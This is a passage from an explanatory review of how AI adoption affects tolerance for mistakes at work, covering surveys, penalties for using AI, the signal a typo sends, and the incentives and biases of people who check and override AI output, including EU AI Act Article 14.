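| Very or extremely important | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.86 | 3.08 |

The survey covered tools, so it doesn't directly measure how people judge colleagues' mistakes. The most likely reason for the gap is that mistakes at work have more serious consequences and someone has to answer for them. The same is true when a person gets a percentage wrong, so people would probably demand more accuracy from a colleague than from a friend helping to plan a holiday. But this would have been true before AI existed. To show that AI had changed the standard, the researchers would have needed to ask about human work as well, and to repeat the question as people's AI tools improved.

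Respondents who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to want more accuracy there than at home, which doesn't fit well with the idea that using AI makes people perfectionists. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that these respondents may be comfortable with occasional errors, though it could also be that people who are already relaxed about errors choose to rely on AI.

These results warrant some caution. The survey dates from September 2024, when people had reason to expect visible mistakes from AI. It also didn't define "accurate", so one person may have meant free of errors and another good enough to use. And the paper excludes 43% of its 300 respondents for not answering both questions, yet reports that only about 14% skipped each one, which could account for at most 28%.

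### Performance reviews, grading, hiring and customers

When employers build AI into performance reviews, they often measure whether people use it, so an employee can fall short without making a mistake. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes firms that track AI use, count it in evaluations and sometimes set a minimum. Workers can game such a target. When one target fell from 200 to 100, the spike in usage moved to 100. Some policies that He and colleagues cite are blunter. Shopify called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

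Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that managers are also unsure how to assess people when AI does part of their work. This uncertainty could make managers stricter or more lenient. The article is based on a British survey commissioned by monday.com, which sells software for managing work.

People may work differently when they expect an AI to judge them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to caption 20 images and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would decide who earned bonuses. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on them. For a given length, their captions were worse by 12 to 20% of a standard deviation. If marks fell after an employer switched to AI grading, the employer might therefore conclude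 that the software was strict, even though the fall was partly due to staff writing differently.

ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026) reports that employers are raising their standards for who qualifies for a job. This finding doesn't show whether they now reject candidates for mistakes they would once have overlooked in an interview exercise.

Most of these settings lack before-and-after evidence on mistakes. A useful study of performance reviews would compare ratings for employees with the same error record before and after their team adopted AI. For student work, teachers could regrade old essays and compare the new marks with the originals. Customer tolerance is harder to measure because total complaints depend on how many mistakes a company makes and how easy it is to complain. Researchers would need the number of complaints per known mistake, such as a wrong bill, with human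 staff responsible in both periods. Surveys of customer patience by companies that sell AI customer service are a poor substitute, because the sellers benefit from an impatient public and a customer's view that five minutes is too long to wait doesn't show how they would react to a wrong bill.

### Penalties for using AI

There is much firmer evidence that people think less of each other for using AI than that workplaces allow fewer mistakes once AI is in use. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites research in which observers saw AI users as less competent and less motivated, and notes that workers increasingly fear looking lazy. In a survey by the training company Blanchard, 65% of respondents had noticed people subtly judging or dismissing others for using AI.

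People also tend to pay workers less for using AI. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In the first, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work on an advertisement. They offered an average of $47 when AI wasn't mentioned and $33 when they had agreed to the designer's request to use it. In another study, participants gave a salaried designer a bonus of $31 without AI and $16 with it. Participants still paid AI users less when the quality of the work was the same, and when their decisions affected real gig workers' pay. They thought that workers who used AI deserved less of the credit.

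Supervisors also place less trust in employees who use AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. The supervisors weren't judging the quality of the report.

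None of this measures tolerance for error, because the worker has made no error. The editor might give a colleague less credit for a flawless report after learning that AI wrote most of it, yet be as tolerant as before of a wrong percentage in a report the colleague wrote alone. A flawless machine wouldn't remove the penalty, because people object to the missing human effort.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured both penalties in the same job. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images each into categories. After choosing an answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A human resources specialist then rated them, and the rating affected their chance of better-paid work. Some freelancers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how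 often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Participants whose switching was visible followed the AI in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was not visible. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, or about 1.4 extra mistakes in 50 images. Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge only how accurately they were likely to do the same AI-assisted task again, so they had no good reason to follow the AI less.

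Their fear was realistic. Almog later asked some of the freelancers to rate one another, and paid them partly according to how accurate their assigned partner was. They still penalized three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A worker who gets one more image right by switching to the AI's answer three more times can therefore expect a slightly lower rating.

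The two penalties can therefore reinforce each other. A worker who avoids AI to look competent makes more mistakes and is penalized for them. Using AI openly earns a worker less credit and offers little protection when something goes wrong, since the business students in the earlier experiment thought less of a peer's poor work if the peer had used AI. Even so, 28% of workers blame their own mistakes on AI, according to the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026).

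Almog's experiment doesn't show whether the penalty for a wrong answer has grown, because all the workers being rated had AI to help them. Adding a group without AI would be a simple way to find out.

### What a typo now suggests

AI may also change what readers infer from a mistake, even if they dislike it no more than before. A typo in a cover letter used to suggest that the applicant wrote poorly or carelessly. Spelling checkers made that inference weaker long ago, and AI can now check grammar, tone and whether a percentage matches its table with little effort from the writer. A reader who finds a mistake may conclude that the writer skipped this check or worked without AI.

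How well a typo predicts an applicant's writing skill depends on who uses the checker. Suppose half of all applicants are skilled writers. Without a checker, 10% of the skilled writers and 40% of the others leave a typo in their letter. The checker removes every typo for anyone who uses it.

| Who uses the checker | Chance that a letter with a typo is from a skilled writer | Chance that a clean letter is from a skilled writer |
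|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 60% |
| 90% of both groups | 20% | 51% |
| 60% of skilled writers, 95% of the others | 67% | 49% |

If skilled and weak writers use the checker equally, typos become rarer, but an employer can infer as much about skill from a typo as before. If skilled writers are more likely to go without the checker, a typo becomes a sign of skill, because most weak writers have let the software fix theirs. In both cases, the employer can learn almost nothing about a writer's skill from a letter without typos.

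An employer may care more about diligence than about writing, though. A typo that a free tool would have removed looks careless, so it could hurt the applicant's chances more than it used to, even though the employer's opinion of the applicant's English hasn't changed.

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper about freelancers, explains that people tend to see effort as a sign of quality. Because they assume that AI-assisted work took little effort, they often rate it as inferior whatever its actual quality. Freelancers depend on public reviews, so they have a strong reason to hide their use of AI. If clients suspect AI in every polished proposal, they may give honest, careful writers less credit for polish than they once did.

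These studies didn't test how readers react to the mistake itself. Researchers could test this by showing employers the same cover letter with and without a typo, and telling some of them that the applicant wrote it at home and others that the applicant wrote it in a supervised room without software. If the typo hurt the applicant more in the first case, employers would be punishing the applicant for not checking the letter with software. Universities could run the same comparison with take-home essays and handwritten exams. With scientific papers, researchers would also have to allow for the author's first language, since awkward English in a manuscript used to reflect where the author grew up more than the quality of the research.

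## What less tolerance for error does to people who oversee AI

Some people's main job is now checking AI output, and anyone who does it well will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the editor moves from handling colleagues' reports to approving AI drafts. A percentage in one draft looks too high, so the editor replaces it with the figure from the published table. But the agency revised its data last week, and the AI had used the new number. The editor has introduced an error into a correct report, and anyone who compares the two versions can see it.

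An overseer checks an AI system's outputs and can correct or reject them. In an override, the overseer replaces the AI's output with their own judgment. Overseers have to act on suspicion, because waiting for certainty would let most errors through, so some of their overrides will be wrong. They have to admit the wrong ones, or nobody learns which suspicions to trust. They also have to keep their jobs afterward, because a successor who knows that the last overseer lost the job over one bad override will probably approve everything.

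### When it makes sense to override

A short calculation shows how punishment changes an overseer's decisions. Suppose the overseer believes the AI's output has a probability p of being wrong. The organization gains B if an override fixes a wrong output and loses C if it spoils a right one. In the second case, the overseer also receives a personal penalty K, such as a bad rating, measured in the same units. The overseer cares about the organization's gains and losses as well as the penalty.

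Compared with leaving the output alone, an override gains B with probability p and costs C + K with probability 1 − p. It is worth making when

pB > (1 − p)(C + K)

which rearranges to

p > (C + K) ÷ (B + C + K)

Suppose fixing an AI's error gains 100 units and overriding a correct output loses 5. With no personal penalty, the overseer should override whenever the chance of an error is above 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%. If overriding a correct output also brings the overseer a personal penalty of 45, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 150, or about 33%.

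At a threshold of 5%, a good overseer will often be wrong. If 100 outputs each have a 20% chance of containing an error, overriding all of them fixes 20 errors, which gains 2,000 units, and spoils 80 good outputs, which loses 400. The organization is 1,600 units better off, although four out of five overrides were mistakes. An overseer who faces the 45-unit penalty leaves all 100 outputs alone, and the 20 errors go through.

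Managers may also punish overseers for letting errors through. If that penalty is M, overseers lose more by leaving a wrong output alone, and the threshold falls to (C + K) ÷ (B + C + K + M).

| Personal penalties | Calculation | Override when the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 ÷ 105 | 5% |
| 45 for a wrong override | 50 ÷ 150 | 33% |
| 45 for a wrong override, 200 for a missed error | 50 ÷ 350 | 14% |
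| 200 for a missed error only | 5 ÷ 305 | 2% |

The situation in the last row leads to excess caution. An overseer who fears only missed errors will override outputs that have a 3% chance of being wrong. In 100 such cases, this gains 300 units by fixing 3 errors but loses 485 units by spoiling 97 good outputs.

Harshness can therefore make overseers defer too much or intervene too quickly, depending on which mistake is punished more heavily. The threshold stays at 5% only if the two penalties are in the same proportion as the harms, so that K ÷ M equals C ÷ B. If the penalty for a missed error is 200, the penalty for a wrong override should be 10. A manager who punishes both mistakes equally will get too few overrides.

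Which penalty is heavier depends on the job. The mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for contradicting a correct AI flag, which would encourage radiologists to defer to the AI. An overseer whose whole task is to catch the AI's errors may face more blame for missing them.

### Why better AI makes an overseer look worse

As an AI system improves, a larger share of its overseer's suspicions will be false alarms, even if the overseer is as skilled and attentive as before. This would happen, for example, to an overseer who suspects 90% of the AI's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones.

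| How often the AI is wrong | Chance that a suspicious output is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

An overseer who acts on every suspicion is right about half the time with the first system, but only 2 times out of 100 with the last. A manager who looks only at the share of overrides that were right will conclude that the overseer has become careless.

A penalty does the most damage in the middle row. A 15% chance of error is well above the 5% threshold, so the organization wants the override, but an overseer who faces the 45-unit penalty won't override until the chance reaches 33%. When the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, even an overseer who faces no penalty should not override on suspicion alone. A check that settled whether the output was wrong would still be worth up to 1.8 units.

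All this assumes that overseers estimate the chance of error correctly and care enough to act on it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many don't, for reasons unrelated to punishment.

### Teachers who left wrong grades in place

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts correct a machine as readily as they correct a colleague. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. Half the teachers believed a colleague had given the grade, and half believed an AI had.

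When the harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair grade. The AI label widened that gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference.

Fear of making a wrong override is unlikely to explain why teachers left the grade alone. A checklist beside the exercise marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so a teacher who read it could be nearly certain that the grade was wrong. Even a heavy penalty for wrong overrides wouldn't then make it sensible to leave the grade alone, and the teachers faced no penalty. The experiment is about trust, or how much weight people give to a source.

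Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took a harsh grade as a sign of a competent grader, and calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. That explanation is shaky because the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to the AI because it seemed more able. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have adjusted them to fit the grades they had just given. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says of the teachers, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant."

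In this experiment, a student with one wrong answer out of five received a lower mark because the teacher thought an AI had done the grading. Teachers let the AI's harsh grade stand but would have softened the same grade from a colleague. The effect was largest among teachers who were younger, better educated or more confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. If the effect holds in real classrooms, a strict AI grader could make schools less forgiving of students' mistakes without any teacher deciding to be stricter.

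### When correcting the AI takes effort

Overseers may also leave an error alone because correcting it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables. Half the people only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

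Those who had to type flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

The override rule can include this effort. Every override takes effort, whether it is right or wrong, so effort adds to the top of the fraction and leaves the bottom unchanged. With no personal penalty and effort counted as 10, the threshold would be 15 ÷ 105, or 14%. The overseer who faced penalties of 45 and 200 had the same threshold, so a manager who sees only how often people override can't tell whether they fear the penalties or find the form tedious.

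Typing seems to have discouraged people from acting on weak hunches, and many of those hunches were wrong. Whether this is good depends on the stakes. Accuracy counts a missed error and a needless correction equally, but if a missed error does 20 times as much harm, an organization should accept many needless corrections to catch a few more errors.

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. The prize was small, and people may already have been trying their best. They corrected 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, and neither a reward nor a threat can give them that understanding.

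Beck and colleagues found that people with a more negative view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also wrongly overrode it more often. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with what Megalokonomou said about the teachers. Beck and colleagues asked about general attitudes to AI a week before the task, whereas the teachers rated a particular grader whose work they had just marked.

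### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Overseers may also miss errors because no single output looks wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they favored it too, in up to 90% of cases.

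The researchers made sure the candidates were about equally qualified, so any one recommendation was easy to defend and the bias showed only in the pattern across many. An overseer who judges one output at a time will see little reason to object, even with a low tolerance for error. Participants who thought the advice was poor or unimportant still followed the bias under some conditions.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) explains that the team simulated the AI's advice because real hiring data is almost impossible to get and because simulation let them set the amount of bias precisely. The participants did not have to answer to an employer or a rejected candidate, so the experiment did not test fear of blame. Its result is evidence of misplaced trust and perhaps haste.

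An earlier study of recruiters gives clearer evidence of reduced effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, followed its advice more automatically, and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker AI. This risk applies especially to near-flawless systems, because overseers have less reason to stay alert when the AI seems better.

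### Mistakes that are awkward to make

Fear of blame is hardest to find in this research, because experimenters rarely punish anyone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, come close to testing it by using a task in which one mistake is socially worse than the other. They asked 373 people to judge whether personal statements, such as an account of a car accident, were true. A fictitious AI gave a verdict on each statement, along with its confidence level. Participants had learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

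People followed the more accurate AI more often. But they departed from it further when it was more confident, particularly when it flagged somebody as lying. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to risk a false accusation. They also found that participants overestimated their own ability to spot lies, which explains part of the result.

If the reluctance to accuse is real, people here face a social penalty for following the machine, so they override it too much. This fits Almog's experiment, in which freelancers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see them doing so. That experiment is the best evidence here on fear of judgment, but it concerned the fear of looking dependent on AI. Overseers who fear wrongly contradicting an AI should instead override it too little, and none of these experiments varied the penalty for wrongly contradicting it.

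Tennis offers some support from outside the laboratory. Once players could challenge their calls, officials shifted toward the mistakes that were less awkward to correct.

### Whether people admit their mistakes

An organization can judge its overseers fairly only if it knows about their mistakes, and research on hospitals shows how misleading the recorded number can be. In the 1990s, the organizational psychologist Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in the better-run units, the opposite of what she had expected. The recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. Another researcher, who didn't know the error figures, observed the units and found that staff discussed mistakes much more openly in some than in others. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better-run units were more willing to report errors and probably didn't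 make more of them.

Eight units is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that open leadership caused the reporting. Edmondson and colleagues later studied 16 hospitals learning a new method of heart surgery and found that leaders of the more successful teams encouraged nurses and technicians to speak up.

Aviation has a formal system based on the same idea. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. NASA was chosen because it has no power to punish them. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license by reporting it within ten days. People often call this "no-blame" reporting, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the regulator can still record that the pilot broke a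 rule.

Suppose two teams of AI overseers each wrongly override the AI 50 times a year. One team reports 40 of these mistakes and the other reports 10. A manager who ranks the teams by reported mistakes will punish the more honest one, and next year both will report 10. The manager also loses the information needed to work out which kinds of suspicion are usually right.

AI oversight differs from flying or nursing in that software can log every override automatically, so an overseer can't hide having made one. The log doesn't show why the overseer acted, though, and may not show whether the AI was right. An overseer who is afraid of the log can easily stay out of it by no longer overriding the AI. Protection for people who report mistakes would do little for overseers unless it also covered mistakes the software had already recorded.

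Evidence from teams that work with AI is limited. The Work AI Institute found that some workers blame their own mistakes on AI. That excuse is less useful to overseers, because their job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

### The argument for removing the human

If people add errors to the work of a machine that makes almost none, the obvious solution is to remove the people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, provide some of the strongest evidence for doing so. They gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, which did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, when both came largely from the same image. The researchers conclude that, unless people can unlearn these mistakes, it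 is usually best to give each case to either a human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI help.

Lie detection gives a starker example. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a machine alone classified 69% of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its classifications. In their own experiment, human involvement either made the AI's results worse or didn't improve them.

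*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar problem in online fact-checking. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. An overseer can therefore be too stubborn in some cases and too passive in others. Lighter penalties for wrong overrides would not fix either problem and could make overseers more stubborn.

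But the rare errors a machine does make may be ones that only a person can catch. The same radiologists did improve when they received contextual information about the patient, and Agarwal and colleagues say that full automation may not be best where people have information the AI lacks. An editor who knows that an agency changed its definition of unemployment last month can catch an error that isn't visible in the draft. A second AI system might miss it, particularly if both systems were trained on similar data.

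Error counts can hide the value of an overseer's corrections. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An overseer fixes 30 of these errors but changes 300 correct outputs to wrong ones, which raises the total to 370.

| | AI alone | AI with overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI that remain | 100 | 70 |
| Errors the overseer adds | 0 | 300 |
| Total errors | 100 | 370 |
| Total harm, in units | 10,000 | 8,500 |

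The harm figures use the earlier values of 100 for an AI error that goes through and 5 for a needless correction. The overseer nearly quadruples the number of errors but still reduces the harm by 15%, so a manager who only counts errors would dismiss a useful overseer. The manager would be right to do so if the overseer made more than 600 needless corrections, or if needless corrections did as much harm as missed errors. The table also leaves out the overseer's salary, which could easily determine whether the overseer is worth employing.

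The reply is weakest where humans and AI struggle with the same cases. If a tumor is too faint for the software, it is probably too faint for a tired radiologist too, and the overseer will catch few of the 100 errors. The reply also holds only if people stay skilled at work they seldom do. Dividing the cases between people and the AI would avoid some of these problems, since people would keep practicing on cases where they have useful knowledge and stop approving thousands of routine outputs. Someone would still have to check a sample of the AI's cases, because otherwise nobody would notice if the AI began to fail.

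### What European law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law, in Article 14 of its AI Act. The article covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

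- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the article requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve every decision.

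These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation became law in July and didn't change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

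One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published. The amendment also no longer requires employers to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, and instead requires them to take measures to support their learning. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU has mainly given itself more time.

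Article 14 gives overseers the knowledge and power to override, but no protection if they are wrong. An overseer can understand automation bias, have a working override button, and still wait for a 33% chance of error before overriding because the last wrong override led to a reprimand. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A generous reading of "support" might include fair treatment after an honest mistake, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

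*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that by focusing on the companies that supply AI, the Act pays too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes how an employer treats a wrong override, which the supplier doesn't control. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because they earn more trust. Its claim that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems goes too far, since the article explicitly names automation bias. But awareness alone is a weak remedy, as the Greek teachers were already skeptical of AI graders and still let the harsh grades stand.

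### Allowing for wrong overrides

The most direct remedy is to let overseers make some wrong overrides without penalty, but a fixed number works badly. If the editor is allowed five wrong overrides a month, and each draft they override has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is an 80% chance that each override is a mistake. The allowance will run out after about six overrides, and the editor will then approve everything until the next month. Alternatively, the editor will save the allowance for emergencies.

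A ratio of wrong overrides to right ones suits the problem better. With the values used above, an overseer could make up to 20 wrong overrides for each right one and leave the organization no worse off, apart from wages. The limit has to be much stricter where needless corrections do more harm. A hospital, for example, could not allow 20 needless operations for each useful one.

Managers can also judge an override by what the overseer knew at the time. The editor who replaced the percentage had checked the published table and couldn't have known about the revision. A reviewer who sees only that the AI was right will call the override a mistake, while one who sees the table as it stood that morning will probably call it sensible. Reviewers should judge the decision before learning who was right, so that hindsight doesn't sway them, and they should review approvals as well as overrides.

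It would help if overseers wrote down a reason and a rough chance that the AI is wrong before they acted. If the editor makes 100 overrides and estimates a 20% chance of AI error for each, about 20 should turn out to be right. If only 5 are, the editor is too suspicious and needs training. The written record would also give the overseer a defense, as a first reading without the AI and a disclosed false-alarm rate did for radiologists in the mock trials. The drawbacks are that it takes time and that some people will write down better reasons than the ones they acted on. A long form could also discourage overrides by adding effort, as the typing requirement did, so a few words and a number are probably enough.

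The third option is to make errors easier to correct. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could flag errors and another could fix them, so that flagging never creates more work for the person who does it. But easy flagging has a risk, because people in their study who could flag with one click raised more false alarms.

False alarms do less harm if a flag leads to a second look before anyone changes the output. That lowers both the effort and C, the harm from being wrong. If C fell from 5 units to 1 and there was no personal penalty, the threshold would drop from 5% to 1%. When an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, a suspicion has a 1.8% chance of being right, so it would then be worth raising. But 98 out of 100 flags would be false, so the second reader would have a dull job and might start dismissing them unread.

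More explanation from the AI may not make people better at overseeing it. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy by nearly 4 points, but they would make the students worse at an overseer's main task, catching the AI's errors.

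None of these remedies keeps an overseer alert when real errors are rare. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, then telling screeners whether they spotted them. An employer could likewise plant known errors in the AI drafts an editor checks, and remove any the editor missed before the drafts went out. The editor would get regular practice, and the employer would learn how many errors the editor catches without waiting for a real one to cause harm. But if the employer punished the editor for each planted error they missed, the editor would soon start rejecting good drafts to be safe.
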